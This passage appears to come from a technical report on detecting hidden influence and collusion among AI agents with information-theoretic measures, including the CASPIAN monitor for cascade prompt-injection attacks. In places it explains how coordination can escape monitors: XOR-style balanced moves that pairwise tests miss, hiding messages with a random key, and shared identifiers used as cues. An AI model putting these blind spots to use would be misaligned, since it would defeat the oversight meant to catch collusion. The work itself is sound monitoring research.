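Transfer entropy is a rate per round and assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout, while directed information is a total for the whole log. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) traces directed information to Hans Marko, who developed a theory of two-way information flow in the 1960s and early 1970s. James Massey took up the idea in 1990 to study channels with feedback, where the channel's output affects what the sender puts in next. He showed that ordinary mutual information gives the wrong capacity for such a channel because it also counts the information that flows back to the sender.

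Let $A^i$ stand for everything A did up to and including round $i$, and $B^{i-1}$ for everything B did before round $i$. Over $n$ rounds, the directed information from A to B is

$$I(A^n \to B^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i; B_i \mid B^{i-1})$$

Each term is almost a transfer entropy. The difference is that $A^i$ includes A's move in the current round, while transfer entropy stops at the round before. Amblard and Michel separate the two parts:

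$$I(A^i; B_i \mid B^{i-1}) = \underbrace{I(A^{i-1}; B_i \mid B^{i-1})}_{\text{transfer entropy}} + \underbrace{I(A_i; B_i \mid A^{i-1}, B^{i-1})}_{\text{same-round term}}$$

The same-round term has no direction, since swapping the sellers leaves it unchanged. Amblard and Michel also show that the mutual information between two complete histories is the sum of the total transfer from A to B, the total transfer from B to A, and the total of the same-round terms. This extends the three-way split of linear dependence, described earlier for Granger tests, to other kinds of data.

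In the copying example, a log of 300 rounds has about 159 bits of mutual information, all of it transfer from A to B (B has nothing to copy in the first round). Suppose instead that both sellers copy the supplier's coin in the same round. Neither seller's past helps to predict the other, so both transfer entropies are zero and all 300 bits of mutual information are in the same-round terms. Directed information includes those terms, so it is 300 bits in each direction, although neither seller influenced the other.

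*Transfer Entropy and Directed Information in Gaussian diffusion processes* (2016) prefers a version without the same-round term for this reason, and notes that Massey's definition served a specific application. In a communication channel, the output follows the input within a single step, so a same-step link has a direction. Both situations occur in the two-seller market. The sellers set their prices simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's price in the same round, and the same-round term should be left out. But they post their messages before setting prices, so A's post in round 50 can affect B's price in round 50. A measure that includes A's posts only up to round 49 would miss this effect. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, says that analysts must specify this timing convention, not infer it after estimation.

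Directed information suits periods when behaviour is changing, such as the first 20 rounds of a market in which sellers are still finding a price, because its terms can differ from round to round. But each log contains only one example of each round, so estimating a single round's term takes many logs. An auditor who can rerun the market could produce them. A monitor with a single log has to assume that the rounds are alike, and then the directed information per round is the transfer entropy plus the average same-round term. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) calls transfer entropy the dominant stand-in for directed information when only samples are available.

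### Estimating it from a finite log

The monitor has to estimate the unknown probabilities in the formulas. The simplest method is to count how often each combination of moves appears in the log. If each seller either raises its price or doesn't, there are eight possible combinations of B's next move, B's last move and A's last move. In a log of 300 rounds, each appears about 37 times on average, which is enough for a rough estimate. With ten price levels there are 1,000 combinations, and adding a second round of history for each seller makes 100,000, so most never appear in the log.

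Rare combinations make unrelated series look linked, because an event that occurs once seems perfectly predictable from whatever preceded it. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, generated unrelated series of 10,000 steps with 25 possible values, and one series appeared to remove more than a fifth of the uncertainty about the other. Twenty-five values give 15,625 possible combinations of three, which is more than the number of steps. For a log of 300 rounds, estimating transfer entropy by counting combinations is probably safe only if moves are grouped very coarsely, such as into up, down and unchanged.

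Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances between rounds instead of sorting prices into bins. Each round is a point whose coordinates are B's next price, B's last price and A's last price. The estimators find the distance from each point to, for example, its fourth-nearest neighbour, then count how many points lie within that distance when some of the coordinates are ignored. Comparing these counts shows whether B's next prices are more alike when both sellers' last prices are similar than when only B's are. *JIDT* (2014), the guide to a software toolkit for such measures, reports that the underlying mutual-information estimator is fairly robust to the number of neighbours used, as long as it is at least four.

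The method assumes that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. According to *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024), this assumption can bias estimates from small samples so badly that they become significantly negative, although the true value cannot be negative. Some researchers therefore trust the method only to tell zero from nonzero. The assumption also fails when sellers repeat exactly the same price, because many points then coincide. Long histories and messages add more dimensions, and according to *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), transfer entropy often becomes impractical for variables with many dimensions.

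Neural networks handle many dimensions better, but they have to learn the probabilities from the log. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) uses a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to estimate transfer entropy through a mathematical lower bound. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025) argue in *TENDE* that methods based on this bound can need exponentially large datasets. They instead use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and report better accuracy on synthetic benchmarks.

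A simpler neural approach is to train two predictors of B's actions, one with access to A's messages and one without, and compare them on data that neither saw in training. Dubnov did this for a simulated four-limbed walker in which each limb's controller received signals about the forces the other limbs were producing. When one limb and the central controller failed together, the signals improved predictions of a limb's commands by 2.28 bits per action on average. But the standard deviation across training runs was 2.32 bits, so the estimate from the same data could vary widely with the random seed. Dubnov also tested the predictions after pairing each action with a message from another moment. If predictions get worse after this shuffling, the timing of the messages mattered, not just their general content.

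Dubnov found that the signals helped to predict the limbs' next commands but gave no equally stable advantage in predicting how far the walker would later stray from its path. Other influences had intervened by then. In the market, this is a reason for a monitor to test whether A's messages predict B's next price before testing whether they predict B's profit.

### Turning messages into probabilities

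Text is difficult for all these estimators because almost every message is new, so there are too few repeats to count. One solution is to reduce each message to a few features. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2012) represents Twitter users' posts by their mix of topics and applies a nearest-neighbour estimate of transfer entropy. However, features capture only what the analyst thought to include. If Seller A ends a post with a full stop to announce a price rise, an analysis based on topics will miss the signal unless it also records the final punctuation mark.

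Another solution is to use an LLM as the estimator. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a message's tokens gives the probability of the message. The LLM was already trained on a large amount of other text, so it can score a single message without training on the log.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, build a measure on this that they call semantic transfer entropy. They score each utterance twice, once with the whole conversation available and once without the other speaker's earlier words. For an utterance by B with tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, the score is

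$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log_2 p(w_i \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \log_2 p(w_i \mid \text{all earlier text except A's})\right]$$

and the average over B's utterances is the semantic transfer entropy from A to B, in bits per token. Suppose Seller A posts that it will hold its price at 1.90 and Seller B replies with a message of five tokens, one of which is "1.90". If the LLM gives that token a probability of 1/2 when it can see A's post and 1/64 when it can't, the token gains 5 bits. If the other four tokens are equally likely either way, the reply scores 1 bit per token.

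For the second score, Goodall and colleagues block the LLM's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, from B's new utterance to A's recent ones. Deleting A's words instead would also change the position of everything after them and the way the LLM represents later replies. Blocking leaves the text intact, but some of A's information can still get through B's earlier replies, which remain visible and which the LLM processed with access to A's words.

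### What 1.70 against 0.05 bits could mean

In 300 written dialogues, one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Semantic transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. The persuader's score was higher in 98 percent of dialogues. The pattern held with two other LLMs, which gave 1.70 against 0.11 and 2.61 against 0.12.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but persuasion is only one possible cause. Persuaders in this task ask questions, such as whether the other person has heard of the charity, and an answer is hard to predict without the question. A persuader who works through a prepared pitch may also be predictable from the pitch so far, whatever the other person says. Both effects would produce the same asymmetry even if nobody changed their mind. The score also had no detectable relationship with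 whether the persuadee donated, so it may reflect who leads a conversation more than who is persuaded.

Speaking order could also contribute to the persuasion gap. Goodall and colleagues alternated who spoke first only in a separate experiment, for which an LLM wrote 3,000 dialogues between flexible and rigid speakers. The difference between directions was much smaller there, with 0.51 bits from flexible to rigid and 0.45 from rigid to flexible. But those speakers were arguing as equals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the persuasion gap is due to order.

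For the persuasion data, Goodall and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for utterance length and general predictability, and the effect of role remained large. But the published sign of that effect matches the averages only if "persuadee" refers to the source of the influence, whereas the paper describes it as the target. Blocking attention may also disturb the LLM, and more so when the blocked text is a long pitch than when it is a short reply. Blocking an equal amount of irrelevant text would help measure this disturbance.

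Their study of therapy sessions is better evidence that the score measures something about behaviour, because it compares people in the same role. Semantic transfer entropy from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in 23 sessions that experts considered low in quality, and 0.76 in 110 high-quality sessions. This fits the theory behind the therapy, in which a good therapist follows the client's lead. However, the low-quality group is small, and with one of the three LLMs the difference was not quite statistically significant.

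A monitor of LLM sellers would face the same difficulties. If Seller A always posts first and Seller B replies, B will appear to be influenced by A even if B sets its price independently. It would be fairer to compare the pair with other pairs that have the same roles and speaking order. The scoring LLM must also be able to recognise the signal. If it can't detect that a full stop means a price rise, seeing the full stop will hardly change its predictions, and the score will be near zero.

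### CASPIAN: monitoring several channels at once

Agents also affect one another through channels that never appear in a message, such as shared files and tools. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that covers several such channels while the agents are still working. It targets what the paper calls cascade attacks, in which an attacker plants a malicious instruction in one agent and the instruction spreads to the others through their normal interactions.

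For every ordered pair of agents, CASPIAN computes a separate influence score for messages, shared memory, tools and execution. The execution channel contains only run-time data, such as delays, token use and errors. In each channel, the system converts the source's and target's activity into short lists of numbers. It predicts the target's current numbers from a running average of the target's own history and measures how strongly the unpredicted part depends on the source. To keep this fast, it replaces values with ranks and treats the result as Gaussian, which makes the score close to a Granger measure on ranked data. It adds less than 1 percent to each turn's running time.

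Venkatesh and colleagues call this a form of conditional transfer entropy, but it uses the source's activity in the *current* turn. This makes it closer to a term of directed information, and it depends on the log recording events within a turn in the right order. The score conditions on the target's own history but not on other agents' activity. If two agents exchange messages while both react to a document from a third agent, some of that shared reaction may count as influence between them.

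The next step, spectral monitoring, covers the whole group. CASPIAN combines the channels into one matrix, with a row and a column for each agent, and computes its two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. These measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence among the agents. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, one pattern dominates and disturbances die out in normal teamwork, while in a cascade influence grows and the second pattern gets closer in strength to the first. CASPIAN therefore issues a warning when $\lambda_1$, the sum $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ and the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ all rise from one turn to the next.

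CASPIAN turns a warning into an alarm immediately if a chain of strong links runs through the group and either the ratio has changed abruptly or the influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits longer the closer the two patterns are in strength (four turns if the ratio is 0.75, ten if it is 0.9). It then raises the alarm if the warning held for at least half of that time and, at least once, the ratio changed abruptly or the influence was spread over several channels.

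Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, each run in four software frameworks for teams of agents. The table compares it with some other detectors in one framework, AutoGen. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a random attack run scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Attacks caught within five turns | AUROC |
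|---|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% | 0.94 |
| LLM judge, whole log | 71% | not applicable | 0.81 |
| BlindGuard, which analyses the network of agents | 65% | 52% | 0.82 |
| LLM judge, last ten turns | 61% | 44% | 0.76 |
| PromptGuard 2, which filters single messages | 28% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Unusual wording (perplexity) | 13% | 8% | 0.58 |

The lead over the other detectors is large, but the first two columns use different criteria. The 5 percent false-positive rate applies to the highest score in a complete run, while the five-turn figure comes from the live alarm rule. An operator therefore can't assume that the live alarm's false-positive rate is as low as 5 percent. The results for another framework, LLM Debate, are also inconsistent. CASPIAN catches 84 percent of attacks there in the comparison with other detectors, but no more than 76 percent of any type of attack in the detailed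 results.

Across all frameworks, the full system caught 79 percent of attacks at the 5 percent false-positive rate. With plain mutual information, which ignores the target's history, it caught 60 percent, and with a standard conditional transfer entropy it caught 75 percent. Conditioning on the target's past therefore accounts for most of the improvement over mutual information. Using messages alone reduced detection to 61 percent, so a monitor limited to the conversation would miss many attacks that the other channels reveal.

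These figures are for attacks that spread, not for collusion. One of the two benchmarks includes scenarios labelled "colluding", in which attackers control several agents, but Venkatesh and colleagues group them with other coordinated attacks and give no separate detection rate. They also did not test whether the system can detect agents that coordinate for their own or their owners' benefit without an attacker.

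The alarm rule may not carry over unchanged. It requires influence to grow, but sellers that settled on a high price early and kept to it would show no growth. The rule also needs more than two sellers. Before computing the singular values, CASPIAN divides each link by the geometric mean of the source's total outgoing influence and the target's total incoming influence. With only two sellers, each link equals both totals, so every link comes out at about 1 however strong the influence is.

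## Joint behaviour: coordination that pairwise arrows miss

Granger tests and transfer entropy can miss two sellers that raise their prices in the same round. They can also miss a seller that responds only to a particular combination of moves by two others. To find these patterns, a monitor has to examine the agents' joint behaviour.

### Matching moves in the same round

Suppose Sellers A and B agree before the first round on a list of rounds in which both will raise their prices. The list covers half of all rounds and has no visible pattern. As with two sellers that copy the same coin flip in the same round, every lagged measure is zero, but the mutual information between their moves is 1 bit per round.

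Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use this quantity, the mutual information between agents' actions, to detect collusion. They describe collusion as covert cooperation between two or more agents to the disadvantage of others. Their method is not tied to one kind of game. They report that it detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where everyone moves at once, and that an extension of it also works in poker, where players act in turn and can't see one another's cards.

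Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable case because game theory supplies the baseline. Opponents can exploit any pattern in a player's moves, so a careful player chooses each move at random a third of the time. Two honest players of this kind share no information. Now suppose that two colluders follow an agreed plan in some randomly chosen rounds and play independently in the rest:

| Rounds in which the pair follows the plan | Mutual information per round |
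|---|---|
| None | 0 bits |
| 20% | 0.05 bits |
| 50% | 0.33 bits |
| All | 1.58 bits |

The score falls much faster than the amount of collusion. Over 300 rounds, independent players would score above about 0.02 bits in 5 percent of logs. A monitor using that threshold would usually catch even the pair that follows its plan a fifth of the time. Over 30 rounds, the threshold is about ten times higher, and the monitor would usually miss that pair.

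Poker has no such simple baseline. If A raises and B then folds, their actions are related, but honest players do this too. A positive score therefore means little until the monitor compares it with the scores of honest players of similar skill in the same game. The two-seller market is closer to poker in this respect, since competing sellers also react to costs, demand and each other.

Even a close look at agents' moves may not show whether they are colluding. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or exploit it. Three entries looked like accomplices planted to help another player, but some of them were just as generous to a strategy the investigators had entered themselves. A correction routine in both that strategy and the tournament's winner had happened to trigger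 this generosity. The paper concludes that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when the behaviour that triggers it would also make sense for an ordinary player.

One way round the missing baseline is to compare a seller with itself. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) considers two players who keep to a profitable arrangement only because each would punish the other for breaking it. In that case, B must behave differently after A defects than after A cooperates. The paper measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If B cuts its price in 60 percent of rounds after A undercuts it and in 10 percent of other rounds, the distance is 0.5. Under the paper's assumptions, punishment that sustains collusion requires a distance of at least

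$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta^*}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight a player gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, $\Delta^*$ is the future profit that punishment would take away, and the denominator is the range of possible profits in one round. With $\delta = 0.95$, a loss of 20 and a range of 10, the minimum distance is 0.1. A smaller distance would rule out this kind of collusion. Competitors also respond to price cuts, so a larger distance would not prove collusion. The comparison also requires a log in which a player defected.

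### Robot football

Another way to deal with the baseline is to condition on whatever all the agents are reacting to, which in football is mainly the ball. In *Quantifying Long-Range Interactions and Coherent Structure in Multi-Agent Dynamics*, Cliff, Lizier and colleagues studied simulated robot football, in which a separate program controls each player. They had only the players' movements, not the programs' reasoning. For every pair of opponents, they computed the transfer entropy from one player's movements to the other's, conditional on the ball's relative position. They then drew an arrow to each player from the opponent it responded to most.

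Across 400 games between two teams called Gliders and Cyrus, the arrows showed all the Cyrus players responding strongly to one Gliders defender, the right centre-back. This suggested that Cyrus preferred to attack down its left wing. Gliders moved defensive resources to that side, and Gliders' average goal difference rose from 1.55 to 1.80 over more than 6,000 games.

This is unusually practical evidence, because somebody acted on the arrows and measured the benefit. But it doesn't show that the defender caused the Cyrus players to move as they did. They may have ended up near that defender because they were attacking on that side anyway. Cliff and colleagues also plot the path of the ball in a single game, and that plot already shows the asymmetry in Cyrus's attacks, so a much simpler analysis might have led to the same change in tactics.

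The strength of an arrow had no fixed meaning either. A player who responds strongly to an opponent may be marking that opponent well or chasing helplessly. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Quantifying Interaction Networks in a Football Match*, Gliders did better against the team Oxsy in games where its defenders responded more to Oxsy's forwards (correlation 0.55). Against Marlik, Gliders did slightly worse when its forwards responded more to the opposing defenders (correlation −0.21).

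Comparing agents with one another may be more useful for finding hidden influence than interpreting a single arrow. Cliff and colleagues mention a study of a robot swarm whose covert leaders had extra information but interacted with the others just as the followers did. The study identified the leaders by their lower transfer entropy.

### Responding to two agents at once

The football arrows are pairwise, and some forms of coordination leave no trace in any pair. Suppose Sellers A and B each flip a fair coin every round and raise their price on heads. Seller C raises its price in the next round if exactly one of them did. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and the four cases are equally likely:

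| A last round | B last round | C this round |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Holds | Raises | Raises |
| Raises | Holds | Raises |
| Raises | Raises | Holds |

C raises its price half the time, so its move has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing only A's move doesn't help predict C's, because C's move also depends on B's. The remaining uncertainty is still 1 bit, so A's move gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits about C's. B's move alone also gives 0 bits. Knowing both moves leaves no uncertainty about C's, so together they give 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

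All the pairwise transfer entropies are zero, so a network of pairwise arrows would show three unconnected sellers. Conditional transfer entropy detects the link, because the transfer entropy from A to C is 1 bit when conditioned on B's past.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use this XOR example in *Information Flows?* to argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow, which they define as information in the target that comes solely from the source's past. Plain transfer entropy misses the influence of A and B on C. Conditional transfer entropy gives 1 bit from A to C and 1 bit from B to C, for a total of 2 bits, although C's move contains only 1.

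James and colleagues find a similar problem with two agents, in a system that works like the earlier example in which seller B switches between two price levels whenever A flips heads. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit because A's past adds that much to what B's own past predicts. But if we start with A's past, which predicts nothing alone, then adding B's past supplies the 1 bit, and the information seems to come from B. According to James and colleagues, it comes from both pasts together, and attributing it to A is a mistake. People make this mistake because they treat conditioning as subtraction, when it can also add dependence, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses.

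The argument is correct about the amount of influence, but whether any influence exists usually matters more for monitoring. In the XOR market, changing A's move in any round would change C's next move, so A influences C in the causal sense. An arrow from A to C would therefore be correct, even if its value should not be attributed to A alone. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty.

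The missed influence is more serious, because the conditional test works only if the monitor includes the right third agent. Among ten sellers, there are 360 ways to choose one target and two sources, and 1,260 ways to choose one target and four sources. James and colleagues recommend hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three or more agents, but a monitor still has to find those links in a finite log.

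Hiding the coordination completely from pairwise tests also requires A and B to each raise their prices in exactly half of the rounds. If B raises its price in 70 percent of rounds instead, A's move alone gives about 0.12 bits of information about C's, which a pairwise test would detect in a log of moderate length. Coordination that develops by accident will therefore probably leave some pairwise trace. Agents that deliberately hide a message could arrange the balance, since scrambling a message with a random secret key uses the same arithmetic.

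### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate these cases in 2010, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

$$I(A,B;C) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either source gives. $U_A$ and $U_B$ are unique to A and to B. $S$ is synergy, which the sources give only together. Three rules for Seller C produce the pure cases:

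| How C sets its price | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A, while B moves independently | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Copies A and B, which always move together | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the XOR rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The decomposition also explains what the familiar measures include:

$$I(A;C) = R + U_A \qquad\qquad I(A;C \mid B) = U_A + S$$

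Pairwise mutual information leaves out synergy. Conditioning on B adds the synergy but removes redundant information, which can hide collusion. If A and B always move together and C follows them, a test for influence from A to C that conditions on B finds nothing, and so does a test from B to C that conditions on A. A monitor that used only conditional tests could therefore miss the influence of two sellers because they coordinate closely.

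Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, which acts as a second source, so it combines unique and synergistic information. James and colleagues suggest that the unique part alone might be a good measure of flow, but say there is no broadly accepted way to calculate it. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses a later measure, intrinsic transfer entropy, that leaves out synergy. If intrinsic and ordinary transfer entropy are equal, the link involves no synergy. For the seller that switches price levels, intrinsic transfer entropy is zero.

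Researchers disagree about the calculation because the data supply only three quantities, the information from A, from B and from both, while the decomposition has four unknowns. They therefore have to define one of the parts, usually redundancy. Williams and Beer's definition takes the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each possible outcome of the target, then averages these amounts. Another definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the smaller of $I(A;C)$ and $I(B;C)$. Both definitions compare the amounts of information the sources give without checking whether it is the same information.

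This can produce synergy between agents that don't interact. Suppose A and B ignore each other and each repeats its own last move in 90 percent of rounds. Let the target be the pair of their next moves. A's last move gives 0.53 bits about this pair, all of it about A's next move, and B's last move gives the same amount about B's next move. Together they give 1.06 bits. Because the two amounts are equal, both definitions classify 0.53 bits as redundant and nothing as unique, which leaves 0.53 bits of apparent synergy. A more natural classification would give each agent 0.53 bits of unique information, with no synergy.

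### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these ideas to LLM agents that cannot communicate. In each round, ten agents running GPT-4.1 each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. Afterwards, each agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. It doesn't see the other guesses or know how many agents there are.

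Agents that all think alike do badly at this task. If the target is 183 and all ten agents guess 18, the total is 180, which is too low. If they all then guess 19, the total is 190, which is too high. The group succeeds only if its members guess different numbers, for example if seven guess 18 and three guess 19.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin. The third prompt kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs. One agent reasoned that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

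Riedl used three main measures of joint structure, each with guesses sorted into two bins, high and low:

- The first tests whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the individual agents do. It subtracts the information that each agent's guess gives about the next error from the information that the current error gives. This can miss synergy when agents are similar, because it subtracts the same redundant information many times.
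- The second takes every pair of agents and calculates the synergy between their current guesses about the pair's next guesses. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.
- The third calculates how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and how much of this the best pair among them would miss.

Riedl compared the real logs with shuffled ones to see what scores arise without coordination. The logs can be laid out as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. A row shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but destroys any stable roles. A column shuffle changes the timing of each agent's guesses to break the alignment between agents. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, the group has structure that the shuffle destroyed.

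On the first measure, only about 3.5 percent of groups were individually significant at the 5 percent level, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. Combining the p-values from all the groups gave a highly significant result, so there may be a small effect spread across many groups. However, a monitor with a single log could not use this test to tell which groups were coordinating.

The pairwise measure detected more, and the prompts made a clear difference:

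| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, using MMI and another bias correction | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Information from three agents about the group's next error | None detected | None detected | Clearly positive |
| Extra information from the third agent | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |

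Across all prompts, changing the definition of redundancy and the bias correction reduced the share of significant groups from 32 to 20 percent. The prompt that asked agents to consider the others had the lowest share of groups with pairwise synergy, yet it was the only one under which combinations of three agents predicted the group's error. Even under that prompt, the best pair contained nearly all of that information. The agents had become more predictable as a group, but Riedl found no sign that this depended on combinations of three. Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as a mix of different roles and a shared goal.

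The pairwise result needs particular caution because its target is the pair's next guesses, as in the example of two agents that ignore each other. The outcome therefore depends on what the column shuffle preserves. Riedl's main text describes a shuffle that keeps each agent's own pattern over time and breaks only the alignment between agents, which would control well for this problem. The appendix instead describes moving blocks of two rounds for all agents at once. This also disrupts each agent's own pattern, so logs from independent agents with regular habits could score higher than the shuffled versions. Removing a straight-line trend, as Riedl also did, would not remove the swings between high and low guesses that this game produces.

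Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that follow a fixed search rule and do not coordinate. With guesses sorted into three bins instead of two, only the prompt about other agents produced significant pairwise synergy beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). When Riedl removed a linear trend instead of using the simulated baseline, only the plain and persona prompts produced significant synergy. Riedl considers the simulated baseline the stricter test. It probably is, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of three conditions is not strong evidence. The data are stronger evidence that joint structure exists than for any particular ranking of the prompts.

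Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed strong evidence of synergy, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the cycle of high and low guesses.

Whatever its exact size, this structure arose without any messages between agents. After each round of guesses, every agent received the same feedback, based on the total. Riedl suggests that the agents adapted to this shared feedback and not to one another individually. Sellers that see only total sales in their market could become linked in the same way, so a monitor can't infer from a high joint score that they have a secret channel.

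It also cannot show collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) argues that a definition of collusion should require active communication, explicit or implicit, and at least one outsider who ends up worse off. The guesses could perhaps count as implicit communication, since they affect the shared feedback. But Riedl's game had no outsiders, and the agents were helping their group reach the total, as the prompt instructed.

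## Shared inputs and shared models as false evidence of influence

The agents in Riedl's guessing game never communicated, but they became linked because they all received the same feedback. A shared input can also produce a false result in a directed test, as it did when both sellers followed a supplier and Seller A reacted first. The measured influence of A on B can then reach its maximum even though neither seller has seen the other's price.

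### A full bit with no influence

Suppose a news service publishes one item about demand each round. The item in round $t$, written $n_t$, is good or bad with equal probability, regardless of what came before. Seller A reads it immediately and raises its price if the news is good, so its action is $a_t = n_t$. Seller B follows the same rule, but its news feed runs one round late, so $b_t = n_{t-1}$.

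B's own past contains only older news, which is no help in predicting $n_{t-1}$. B's next move is therefore still a fair coin, and $H(b_t \mid b^-)$ is 1 bit. But A's past includes its last move, which matches B's next one exactly:

$$a_{t-1} = n_{t-1} = b_t$$

Adding A's past leaves no uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 − 0 = 1 bit per round. In the other direction it is zero, because B's past contains only news that A has already acted on. If the monitor also conditions on past news, written $n^-$, the false link disappears:

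$$T_{A \to B \mid N} = H(b_t \mid b^-, n^-) - H(b_t \mid b^-, n^-, a^-) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* calls this the common driver effect. Information appears to flow from whichever series receives the input first. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes a similar case, in which ordinary transfer entropy gave a false link between two variables and conditioning on a third revealed that it drove both.

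If the log omits the news, the full bit remains. If the log contains the news with occasional errors, part of the bit remains, because A's past still reveals the true news when the log is wrong:

| Rounds in which the log has the wrong news | Transfer entropy left after conditioning |
|---|---|
| None | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 50%, so the logged news is useless | 1 bit |

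Even the 1 percent case would usually trigger an alarm. It produces about three errors in 300 rounds, and both sellers depart from the logged news in exactly those three rounds. If two unconnected sellers each departed from the news in three random rounds, all three rounds would match in about one in four million logs.

Conditioning can also hide real influence. Suppose B has no news feed and copies A's last price. The log is then identical in every round to the one in which B reads the news late, so the conditional transfer entropy is again zero, even though A now determines everything B does. No statistical method can tell these two markets apart from their logs.

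If A sometimes departs from the news, we can distinguish B copying A from B reading the same news. Suppose A does the opposite of what the news suggests in a random 10 percent of rounds. If B copies A, it copies these departures too, and the transfer entropy from A to B, conditional on the news, is 0.47 bits. If B reads the news instead, the transfer entropy is zero. The evidence for influence therefore comes from the moves by A that no shared input explains.

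### What AI agents have in common

Human traders also read the same news, but AI agents can share much more, and some of it is easy to overlook.

| Common driver | How it could link the two sellers | What the monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | Both react to the same cost index, one more slowly | The data each seller received, with arrival times |
| System prompts | Both owners use the same template for instructions | The full prompts |
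| Retrieved documents | Both searches return the same trade article | The text each search returned |
| Schedules | Both reconsider their prices at midnight | The times at which each agent started |
| Underlying model | Both turn similar inputs into similar prices | The model's name and version, and its usual behaviour |

Even an irrelevant string of characters can be a common driver. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four agents that could not communicate with one another. Each agent chose whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if about a third of its members took part. The prompt also contained an identifier, a random number written as 32 characters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to use this number as a source of randomness, taking part when it fell in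 the lowest third of its range.

When each agent had a different identifier, the groups behaved much as if their members had chosen independently. When all four members received the same identifier, 91 percent of Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices. The average participation rate barely changed, so no single agent's record would look wrong. Identical prompts alone don't explain Sol's result, because its groups were unanimous only slightly more often than chance when they received no identifier.

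Ezaki and colleagues then explicitly told the agents to choose at random and independently. With a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the expected 18 and 40 percent. A common start time had a different effect. Some identifiers begin with their creation time, and when four agents received such identifiers created in the same millisecond, more than 90 percent of agents participated.

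If the log left out the identifier, a monitor would see unanimous groups with no recorded reason. This is hidden dependence by the definition used here, but it would be a mistake to infer a secret channel from it. Ezaki and colleagues point out, however, that agents could collude by using a shared identifier as a cue, although the experiments did not test this.

### How alike different models are

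Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often LLMs give the same answer without any contact. They asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower, with no reward for matching anyone. Two copies of the same model agreed 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 36 percent across all pairs of models and 14 percent for pairs of people.

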